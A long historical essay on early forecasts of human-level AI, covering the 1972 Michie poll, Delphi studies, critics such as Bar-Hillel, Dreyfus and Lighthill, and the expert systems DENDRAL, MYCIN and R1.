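The respondents also estimated when there would be significant industrial spin-off, when machine intelligence would contribute to studies of the brain, and when studies of the brain would contribute to machine intelligence. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that for the time being one could only record samples of subjective opinion. Beyond reporting the poll, he did not say how long it would take to bring the first primitive working models up to near-human performance.

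Two questions were about the consequences of success. In answer to one, most respondents thought it would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. The other was about the risk of an "ultimate 'takeover' of human affairs by intelligent machines". About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie did not report how many people skipped the question. The word "ultimate" also set no time limit, so a person could think the risk substantial and still not expect a takeover for centuries.

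Michie also described a more immediate worry. A working party sponsored by the Rockefeller Foundation, which met at Lake Como in June 1972, considered what might happen as cities linked the computers that ran their telephones, sewage, police and banks. People could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. Machines well short of adult intelligence could create this problem, so someone who worried about it might still have called the risk of a takeover negligible.

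### Who ran the 1972 poll?

Nobody seems to know who ran the poll that Michie reported. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes on its *Michie Survey* page that it is unclear whether Michie ran it himself and that his article has little about the method. The same data seem to appear in a 1973 table by Oscar Firschein and Stephen Coles, who co-wrote the Delphi study published that year. The two may have run the poll, or they and Michie may have used the same source.

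Michie left out details that readers need to judge the poll. He did not report how the organisers chose the sixty-seven people or how many others declined to answer. If the organisers mostly asked people who worked on machine intelligence for a living, they probably missed some of the strongest sceptics. He also did not define "adult human level", so one respondent may have pictured a machine that could hold a sensible conversation, and another a machine that could do any job.

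There is also some doubt about the 27% who expected to wait twenty years or less, because AI Impacts states that almost all the respondents expected to wait longer. But on the same page, it describes the respondents as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Perhaps they chose from a short list of round numbers and most of the 27% picked "20". In that case, hardly anyone expected a machine of this kind much before 1992.

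### Prototype dates and commercial dates

The third survey was also a Delphi study, this time of AI experts. Its organisers worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto and at the Stanford Research Institute, where Shakey was built. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) first divided the field into areas and thought up products that progress might lead to. They then asked the experts to date the prototype and the commercial version of each product. The experts also judged whether various applications and social effects were possible, and whether they were desirable.

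Asking for two dates was an improvement on the RAND study. When the automation panel predicted the "widespread use" of household robots, its members had to guess both when engineers could build one and when enough people would buy one. If the date passed without widespread use, nobody could tell which guess had been wrong. With a separate prototype date, a working robot that was too expensive for most homes could have shown that the panel was right about the engineering and wrong about the market. The prototype date is more useful for a forecast of common sense, since a machine can have an ability long before anyone finds a way to sell it.

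Firschein and colleagues themselves wrote that machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

### Were the founders unusually optimistic?

Simon, Good and Minsky were more optimistic than most respondents to the 1972 poll, about three-quarters of whom expected to wait more than 20 years. Simon had written in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which left eight years at the time of the poll. Good's latest central date was about 1994, and Minsky's "generation", counted from 1967, would end in the 1990s. All these dates fall within 20 years of the poll or only slightly beyond. A researcher who said "give us 15 years", which Darrach reported in *Life* as a common remark in 1970, would also have been in the quarter with the shortest forecasts.

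Muehlhauser suspected that most early researchers were more sceptical than the few who published dates. The poll gives him some support, but less than it seems to, because it was taken in 1972 and can't settle what the field believed when the boldest forecasts came out. Simon made his forecast in 1960, before McCarthy and Hayes had described the frame problem and before researchers had absorbed the failures in machine translation. Many of the sixty-seven people polled might have agreed with him then and changed their minds by 1972.

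The RAND study is closer in time, but its panel was not made up of AI researchers. The panel's forecast for a machine with a high IQ score was 1990, ten years after Simon's deadline for a machine that could do everything. The members who answered "never" to the original question, about the most significant intelligence on earth, differed from Simon even more, although his forecast was not quite about that.

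### What a date means without a probability

The 1972 figures show that 27% of the respondents predicted human-level intelligence by 1992, which is different from a 27% chance of it arriving by then. Each respondent gave a number of years, and Michie reported nothing about how sure they were. One person may have been nearly certain of "20 years", while another gave the same answer but thought 50 almost as likely. McCarthy reportedly thought that it would take between four and four hundred years, and anyone who held that view would have had to pick a single answer that left out most of what they believed.

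This makes the forecasts hard to score, since nobody can tell the respondents who were nearly certain of 1992 from those who gave it an even chance. The category "more than 50 years" loses even more information, because it covers both a person who expected the machine in 2025 and a person who thought it impossible. The first person's view was closer to that of someone who answered "50" than to the second person's.

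The RAND study did better here, even though it was eight years older. On average, the date its panels gave a 90% chance was 1.8 times as far off as the date they gave a 50% chance. If that ratio held for the IQ machine, whose median date of 1990 was 26 years away, the panel's 90% date would have been around 2011. A reader who saw only the median would have thought the experts much surer than they were.

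The quartiles show how far the members differed from one another, not how much each doubted their own answer, and a group can agree closely on a date that every member considers shaky. The Delphi method also produces some of the agreement itself. Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width when they asked a question again, and to about three-quarters on the automation panel. Some members had no doubt heard a good argument, but others may just have moved towards the group's answer. The organisers conceded that seeing the group's answers puts mild social pressure on people even when everyone is anonymous, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

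Later surveys specify a probability in the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, reports the year by which machine learning researchers thought there was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". Its organisers also resurveyed some people from an earlier survey to distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who responded. The two were hard to separate on the RAND automation panel, where four people stayed for all four rounds.

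Even without probabilities, the 1972 poll is good evidence that there was no consensus. Respondents were split over whether the goal was about twenty years away, about fifty, or more than fifty. Michie did not report why the largest group expected it to take more than fifty years, but some sceptics of the time explained their reasons at length.

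## Who expected it to take far longer, and why?

### The box in the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gave one of the earliest detailed arguments for a long wait. Bar-Hillel, the logician who had criticized McCarthy's Advice Taker in 1958, argued that a computer working alone could not match a qualified human translator, because even very simple sentences require knowledge that a computer does not have.

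In Bar-Hillel's example, a small boy named John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only something to write with or an enclosure where a small child can play, readers pick the enclosure without noticing that they had a choice. Bar-Hillel explained that they can do this because they know roughly how big these things are, and so know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Grammar can't settle the choice because both readings are grammatical, and a dictionary only lists the two meanings.

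Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that anyone could decide what an ambiguous word meant by seeing enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel agreed that this was true of intelligent readers, but thought that Weaver and almost everyone after him had wrongly extended it to machines. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer tell which kind of pen the story meant, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

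Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People don't store all these facts but infer each one when they need it. He granted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would. He had found the same gap in the Advice Taker.

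He admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they sometimes did occur, a human editor would have to check the computer's work. He also warned against assuming that a program which solves 80% of a problem is nearly finished. The other 20% would take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and a few per cent would remain out of reach however hard people tried.

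Margaret Masterman, who worked on machine translation in Cambridge, had read an earlier version of Bar-Hillel's argument. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (Masterman, 1959) she called his example sentence a trick. He had made it by reversing an ordinary one, "The pen is in the box", and she reported that English speakers did not understand the result when they heard it. She wanted any counterexample to come from a real text, with at least a page of context. She also thought a program could handle the sentence with a thesaurus, which groups words by meaning, if the thesaurus had an entry for "in".

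The difficulty remains, although Masterman had a point about the example. If the entry for "in" favoured enclosures, the program would misread "The ink was in the pen", and a special rule for ink would not help with other sentences. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had produced the first mechanical dictionary, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for the hope of fully automatic translation (Oettinger 1963). In 1966 a committee advising the US government found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific texts. According to a history that Muehlhauser consulted, the government then cancelled all funding for translation projects.

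Bar-Hillel's more careful claim, that fully automatic translation of high quality would not come in the foreseeable future, was right for decades, but he was wrong that no imaginable program could work out which kind of pen the story meant. Present language models correctly choose the playpen. They use the surrounding words, as Weaver proposed, but only after training on an enormous amount of text, which contains a great deal of information about what fits into what. So Bar-Hillel was right that a machine needs more than the passage itself, but nobody had to write the encyclopedia entry by entry. He had allowed for this in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey to which he attached his demonstration, where he doubted only that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would ever consistently translate well.

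### Shannon's different kind of computer

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed doubts about the computers themselves at the 1961 panel discussion where Minsky offered his bets on the IBM 704. Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly. But in the remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, he added that a machine imitating another usually runs much more slowly than the original. He also said that it can imitate only what somebody can describe in full detail, which nobody could do for the brain.

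Shannon thought that brains and computers worked very differently. One wrong connection would usually make a computer malfunction, while a brain kept working with many faulty parts. A computer also did one small operation at a time, while a large share of the brain's nerve cells were active at once. He suspected that machines would need a new design to translate or recognise patterns efficiently. Their components would work in groups, and the job of any single component would be hard to describe. He thought such a machine might be very difficult to invent.

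In 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb. He did not expect spectacular results in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells, unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough. The largest simulations had a few thousand cells, while he put the number in the brain at ten billion, which was far too low. He thought the problem of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over was "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to face it.

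Shannon gave no date for human-level intelligence, but he had a better idea than most of his contemporaries of what would work. A language model spreads each of its abilities over a vast number of simple parts, and engineers usually can't say what any one part is for. He was less accurate about the hardware, because language models run on digital chips, though ones that do many operations at once.

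John Pierce of Bell Labs was a little more doubtful than Shannon. At the same discussion, McCarthy told him that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false", because it was static and relied on current computers and on practices already becoming obsolete. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and complained that people liked to talk about future developments that nobody could rule out. This was a fair criticism of promises without dates, but Pierce made no forecast of his own, saying he did not know what would happen. McCarthy was right that computers would change enormously, and Pierce lost nothing by ignoring the promises for the next few decades.

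### The man who climbed a tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much longer case. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI research led by Newell and Simon. RAND published his findings as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), and he later expanded them into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

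Dreyfus thought AI research kept repeating a pattern of early success, optimism and then unexpected difficulty. Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced a chess program in 1958, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that few experts would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but none were by then. Even Bar-Hillel had been too hopeful about machines that read print. In 1959 he relayed an estimate that a reliable, versatile one was five years away, but in 1963 Oettinger expected print readers to handle only very uniform type for the foreseeable future.

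Optimists could reply that slow progress was still progress. The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. The climber is closer to the moon, but he can never get there by climbing better. (*Fortune* later used the term "first-step fallacy" for this mistake.) Some first steps do lead to the goal, so the comparison alone could not show that AI researchers were making the same mistake. Dreyfus also had to identify something that their methods could never reach, and he described three human abilities that he thought their programs lacked.

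He called one of them fringe consciousness, meaning that people take account of things they are not attending to, such as a ticking clock they notice only when it stops. A chess player recorded thinking aloud first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving, so Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking every possibility. Programs had to check possibilities, and the rules of thumb that saved them time could make them skip the best move.

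People can also tell the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned proofs in logic by setting minor details aside. They had sorted its twelve rules for changing an expression into eight that made essential changes and four that did not. Dreyfus objected that the sorting was the part that took insight, and that people had done it before the program started. If another program did the sorting, it would need its own way of telling what mattered, which someone would have to supply, and so on without end.

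Dreyfus called the remaining ability ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Neither listener needs an exact distance. A program that had to fix the meaning of every word precisely would reason in a circle, because the meaning of each word depends on the others. Dreyfus quoted the story of the toy box as evidence that translators had run into this problem.

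Betting on horses takes all three abilities. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program would never finish examining every such fact, and if it left some out, it would occasionally miss the one that decided the race. Dreyfus thought that people kept an unlimited range of such facts at the fringe of consciousness, and that no programmer could list them.

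### Papert's reply

Brey recounts that Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously. Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He said he was disputing Dreyfus's arguments, not the conclusions, which Papert's own "maiden Aunt Agatha" believed just as firmly.

Papert's main objection to Dreyfus was that the failure of one method does not show that a problem has no solution. Dreyfus wrote as though a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every item in turn, although programmers knew faster ways. Papert also defended Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of making misleading claims. He argued that Simon and Newell had openly reported the technical problems in their programs, and that Dreyfus had simply declared those problems to be obstacles for all possible programs.

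Papert did not accept introspection as evidence either. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he was not aware of the separate cells in his retina that detected it. He argued that how thinking feels is therefore a poor guide to how the brain thinks, and a worse one to how a machine must. He added that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the tasks had been too much for the "puny machines" of the first decade, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them.

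He denied that the field had stagnated, and compared it to aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of the 1960s worked on specialised problems and mostly could not have built an aeroplane by themselves. Someone who counted only finished machines would mistake this specialisation for a lack of progress. A chess program had also beaten Dreyfus while his latest paper was in press.

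The defeat showed that Dreyfus had misjudged how well programs now played, but it did little to weaken his argument about everyday life. He had already conceded that in chess, which has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, the obstacle was only practical. Papert was right that an untried method might succeed where the known ones had failed, but that was no basis for predicting whether researchers would find one in five years or in fifty.

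### Hand-written rules and digital computers

Muehlhauser read the RAND report in 2016 and thought Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He noted that Dreyfus used the term "digital computer" carelessly. In Muehlhauser's reading, when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he meant one programmed by the methods of the time, which relied on rules and symbols that people had written down.

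Some passages support this reading. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry, though nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He also wrote that only experiment could determine how far faster machines and cleverer programs would get. But in his summary, he divided intelligent activity into four types and wrote that significant progress in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. A new programming method would not meet that requirement.

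Dreyfus's view of hand-written rules has held up well. Researchers never got general common sense from them, and the builders of language models succeeded without having to write down what people know.

Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers in general. A language model runs on digital hardware in discrete steps of arithmetic, and it can interpret "stand near me" sensibly to suit the setting. It turns each word into a long list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts the list based on the surrounding words. It therefore does not have to settle one word before starting on another, so the circle that worried Dreyfus does not stop it. No programmer has to list the relevant facts or mark the essential ones, because training determines how much weight the model gives each part of the text.

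In lecture slides on Dreyfus's *Alchemy and AI*, the computer scientist Michael Wollowski (2024) reviewed the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. He judged that neural networks now outperformed people at games, translation and pattern recognition, but not at problem solving. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, so that exception is out of date for mathematics. Language models still misjudge what is relevant, as when they change an object that an action didn't affect. But people make such mistakes too, so occasional errors are not evidence of a limit on all digital computers.

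Dreyfus had considered machines that learn, including a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that devised its own tests for recognising patterns. He pointed out that it recognised only five letters. He argued that learning could not overcome the difficulties, because learning a language already requires the human abilities that programs lacked. This was his most important mistake, because a network that starts with none of those abilities can acquire equivalent ones, given enough text and a large enough machine.

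Papert's remark about size therefore looks better now than it did in 1968, although he did not champion neural networks, the approach that later supported it. In 1969 he and Minsky published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things. Funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing, according to a textbook Muehlhauser cites.

### Lighthill's three categories

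One British sceptic was James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. The Science Research Council, which funded AI research and other university science, asked him for an outsider's view of the field. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with several replies in a collection that became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

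Lighthill sorted the research into three categories:

- A, for advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at a particular job, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical.
- B, for building robots, covered programs and devices that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He also called this category a bridge, because its supporters hoped that it would help the other two.
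- C, for computer-based research on the central nervous system, covered models that biologists and psychologists could compare with their data.

He found some respectable achievements in A and C, though fewer than researchers had hoped. Progress was much worse in B, where he put "common-sense problem solving", the use of everyday language, and the coordination of eye and hand.

Lighthill mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. Programs had avoided it only when people supplied a lot of knowledge about one narrow subject. The best chess programs played like an experienced amateur at an English county club, and he credited even that to the people who had worked out how the program should judge a position. He admired a program by Terry Winograd that could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table. But it needed a large computer just to hold a slow conversation about the blocks, and he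 expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

Some scientists had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He thought it unrealistic to expect a highly general system that could handle a large store of knowledge and learn or organise itself to be developed in the twentieth century. He expected the field to break up over the next 25 years. Work on advanced automation would join the industries that used it, computer-based research on the central nervous system would join psychology and biology, and the robot builders would lose first their prestige and then their money. He refused to speculate beyond 2000.

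Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied to Lighthill that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and developed rules of thumb to contain it. Nobody could yet know how well these would work with a very large store of knowledge, so Sutherland called Lighthill's pessimism on this point almost "an act of faith".

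Michie compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test their theories. He argued that the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. AI needed a similar theory of intelligence, and Michie admitted that this theory was still primitive. He also complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions.

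McCarthy, one of those Americans, answered in March 1974. Like Sutherland, he thought the three categories left out the main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application or brain. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy pointed out that these relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway, and argued that a system would need AI to find an unprepared dirt strip and notice the cows and potholes on it. But he conceded that some colleagues had promised too much. They had invented a scheme they thought could solve any problem, and had published predictions that might have come true if the scheme had been that general.

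Lighthill was right that the twentieth century would end without a general system of the kind he described. He also predicted that the robot builders would lose their funding, but this shows less foresight because his own report helped to bring it about. British scientists and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The United States is a fairer test of his forecast about general systems, since Michie estimated that its research effort was at least twenty times Britain's. Nobody there had built such a system by 2000 either.

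Language models are now highly general, contain a great deal of knowledge and organise it through training. They do not search through combinations of stored facts, so the combinatorial explosion did not prevent their development. Lighthill had identified a real obstacle to the methods of 1972, and he was careful not to claim that it would still apply in the next century.

### Five to 500 years

McCarthy thought much better of the research than Lighthill did, but by 1974 he no longer thought it possible to estimate how far off a program with human-level intelligence was. He wrote that reaching it would almost certainly take conceptual breakthroughs, and that until those came nobody could tell what programs to write. He had suggested in 1973 that a single breakthrough on the scale of relativity might be enough, so the wait might still be short.

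He was more willing to commit to a forecast about a narrow task. He had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978, but he would not guarantee master-level play even within twenty years.

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus expected a long wait because they thought they had found specific obstacles that looked very large. McCarthy expected one because it was not known what remained to be done. But not knowing is no more reason to expect a long wait than a short one, and it is a reason to doubt any confident date, early or late.

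McCarthy did eventually give some figures. In a 1977 article found by Muehlhauser, he said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". He gave the same range for domestic robots in a 1978 article.

Counted from 1977, the range runs from 1982 to 2477. It is a forecast in the sense that it would have been wrong if someone had built the machine before 1982, and will be wrong if nobody has built one by 2477. It also excludes the view that such a machine is impossible. But it gives almost no indication of when to expect the machine within those five centuries. If every year in the range is equally likely, the machine has an even chance of arriving by about 2229. If each doubling of the wait is equally likely, so that a wait of 5 to 10 years is as likely as one of 50 to 100, it has an even chance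 of arriving by 2027.

McCarthy did not say how likely he thought each part of the range was, and he probably had no particular probabilities in mind. He gave the same numbers for AI in general and for a household robot, so the range looks more like a joking refusal to name a date than a forecast. His remark about the Einsteins was more informative, because it meant he did not expect money and effort to be enough until somebody had a new idea.

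## Why did expert systems work without common sense?

The 1970s produced expert systems rather than McCarthy's Einsteins, and several of the best came from his own university, Stanford. An expert system applies specialists' rules, written down by hand, to one narrow field. Like chess programs, these systems could do things people find hard without having common sense. Some matched professionals at work that takes people years to learn, though none could have worked out that a dropped glass breaks.

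### Eleven million molecules

The biologist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL at Stanford in the mid-1960s. It was meant to work out how the atoms in an unknown organic compound fit together. Chemists can analyze such a compound with a mass spectrometer, which breaks up its molecules by bombarding them with electrons and records the masses of the fragments. Knowing which atoms a molecule contains isn't enough to determine its structure, because the same atoms can usually join in a great many ways.

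In 1973 Michie gave figures for how far DENDRAL could narrow down a molecule's possible structures. Di-n-decyl ether is an oxygen atom with a straight chain of ten carbon atoms on each side, but its formula allows 11,428,365 different structures. Using the mass spectrum and its rules about chemistry, DENDRAL cut these to 22,366. Nuclear magnetic resonance can reveal how many methyl groups the molecule has (a carbon atom with three hydrogens, as at the end of a chain), and with that number the program narrowed the candidates to one. The spectrum eliminated a smaller share of the candidates for one amine, leaving nearly 1.3 million out of 14.7 million, though the methyl count again reduced them to one. For a branched ether, 21 candidates remained at the end.

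DENDRAL built each structure piece by piece and used its rules to abandon bad ones early, so it did not have to draw all eleven million and then cross most of them out. Suppose it has linked a carbon, an oxygen and another carbon, and could next end the chain with a methyl group. That fragment would have a mass of 59, and some molecules containing it should lose just the methyl group, which has a mass of 15. So the program checks the spectrum for a peak at 59 and another at 15 below the mass of the whole molecule. If it doesn't find them, it drops that step and every structure that would follow from it.

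DENDRAL used heuristic search, as the theorem-proving programs did, but its rules of thumb came from chemists and were about chemistry. Michie reported that it was by then better than post-doctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compound.

### Power and knowledge

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history of a later Stanford program, describes DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. The change seems to have been partly accidental. In *Foreword*, his introduction to the same book, Newell recalled that DENDRAL began as a study of scientific induction and that people only gradually came to see it as an expert system. He traced the interest in expertise to Joel Moses's 1967 MIT dissertation, which described a program that solved calculus integrals.

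By the mid-1970s, researchers had a theory to go with the practice. Goldstein and Papert wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that a decade of experience had ended the early hope of finding a few all-purpose techniques, because uniform search methods had proved "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that involve a lot of knowledge. They borrowed two labels from Minsky and Papert. The power strategy is to look for a general improvement, such as a new kind of computer or a better way to search, that would help equally with any subject. The knowledge strategy is to look for better ways to express, recognise and use particular facts.

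Michie used a puzzle of McCarthy's to show how a particular fact can replace a search. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. A program that tries one arrangement after another runs into the combinatorial explosion, and would be hopeless on a bigger board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each and cannot cover the board. Thinking of the colours makes the search unnecessary, but researchers did not know how to get a program to do that.

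The new strategy changed what people forecast. Simon's 1960 forecast had covered any work a man can do. In the mid-1970s Feigenbaum looked five years ahead and expected programs that would perform very well on carefully limited tasks in science, medicine and management. He thought that even a general assistant for office work would take much longer. In 1973 Firschein and colleagues had similarly asked experts to predict dates for particular products. Such forecasts are much easier to check, but we can learn almost nothing from them about common sense, because the forecasters chose tasks that did not seem to need it. People still guessed when human-level intelligence would arrive, as McCarthy did with his range of five to 500 years, but nobody needed such a date to plan the next expert system.

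### Working through a MYCIN rule

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL in the early 1970s. It advised physicians on which antibiotics to give for bacterial blood infections and later for meningitis. Shortliffe reports in *Details of the Consultation System* that it originally had 200 rules, and an editorial note puts the number at almost 500 by 1978. The rules were stored in a knowledge base, and a separate inference procedure determined which to apply and when.

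van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints one of them, Rule 36. If an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. It is not a probability, although the idea behind it comes loosely from probability theory.

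MYCIN works backwards from what it has to find out:

1. To recommend a drug, the program needs the identity of the organism, so it retrieves all the rules that draw a conclusion about identity. Rule 36 is one of them.
2. Rule 36 needs the result of the stain. If no other rule can provide it, a question appears on the terminal, and the physician types "neg".
3. The program gets the shape and the response to oxygen in the same way. Suppose the physician is sure of the stain and the shape but gives the oxygen result a certainty of only 0.8.
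4. The three conditions together count as only as certain as the weakest, 0.8. The program multiplies this by the rule's own 0.6, which gives *Bacteroides* a certainty of 0.48.
5. Other rules then add evidence for or against *Bacteroides* and its rivals. Several organisms can remain plausible at once, and the program tries to find treatment that covers all the likely ones.
6. For *Bacteroides*, Rule 60 lists five drugs. Clindamycin and chloramphenicol come first at 0.99 each, well ahead of erythromycin at 0.57.

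A physician who wondered why the program had asked a question could type WHY instead of answering, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed why the program needed that rule's conclusion. This made it easier for the physician to spot a bad line of reasoning.

### MYCIN against the physicians

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with physicians at treating meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty and three less senior people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was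 a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each | 42.5 to 62.5 (average 55.5) |
| Senior fellow in infectious diseases | 48 | 60 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 | 57.5 |
| Senior resident | 36 | 45 |
| Senior medical student | 24 | 30 |

MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, while in three of the ten cases the student did not. The hospital's own physicians covered them all too, but they tended to do it by prescribing several drugs at once.

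The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as a specialist, but only weak evidence that it prescribed better, because MYCIN beat the best of the five specialists by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases. The raters also often disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin, while the other four raters wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

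The written summaries made the comparison fair, but they also removed most of the need for common sense. Someone had already examined the patient, decided what to record, and put it into medical language. The human prescribers didn't have to do this work either, but unlike the program, they could have done it.

### A world of 120 organisms

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, MYCIN's builders explained that their method worked for problems in a "closed world", where a limited vocabulary is enough to describe everything that matters. The answer should come from a list drawn up in advance, and the program should only have to explain a single snapshot of the data, instead of following events as they unfold. MYCIN's list had 120 organisms. In 1975, by Shortliffe's count, the program used 65 kinds of fact about patients, cultures, drugs and so on.

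These limits let MYCIN avoid nearly every difficulty that had troubled the field since 1958. The specialists who wrote its rules could list the facts that usually decide between two bacteria, unlike Dreyfus's gambler, who could never list all the facts that might decide a horse race. They relied on the physician to notice anything odd. Physicians typed single words or standard phrases, so the program never had to work out whether "pen" in a sentence like "The box was in the pen" meant a writing tool or an enclosure.

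The frame problem did not come up either, because MYCIN recommended a treatment and stopped. As McCarthy pointed out in *Common Sense Knowledge*, MYCIN did not predict what the treatment would do to the patient. The physicians who supplied the rules had already considered those effects. Nobody could ask the program when a patient would be ready to go home, or what might go wrong with penicillin.

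R1, later called XCON, also benefited from a closed world. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered minicomputers as collections of parts. R1 worked out how to turn an order into a complete machine whose parts fitted together. Its rules ran forwards from the order instead of backwards from a goal, but the relevant facts were again easy to list, since a manufacturer knows what it sells. An often repeated estimate is that R1 was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. The estimate depends on a guess about what the orders would have cost without the program, but Digital kept using R1 for years, which suggests that the savings were real.

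MYCIN was never put to comparable use. Its builders had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge base in 1978. It could prescribe well from a summary, but that wasn't enough to make it useful in a hospital. Senator (2026) argues more generally in *Implications for AI Research* that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that only diagnoses doesn't save much time.

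### The patient with cholera

McCarthy used MYCIN as his main example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984). He called expert systems "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the uses their designers had planned and usually did not detect when a problem was beyond their limits.

If a physician enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would most likely be dead. Cholera kills through fluid loss, which continues while the antibiotic is working. MYCIN could not represent this, since its rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but not to illness or death. Even a program that included death would have had to reason about two processes going on at once. McCarthy called finding a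 convenient way to express such knowledge a major unsolved problem.

The example is a little unfair, since MYCIN's builders designed it for blood infections and meningitis, and a specialist could have added a rule about replacing fluids. But that rule would have fixed only cholera. It also matters that the program gave any answer at all. When a user typed in a bacterium it didn't recognize, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which was understood only after MYCIN was finished, the program replied "unrecognized response". That was inconvenient but safe. The cholera advice was dangerous because the program had enough information to make a recommendation but not enough to detect that it was bad.

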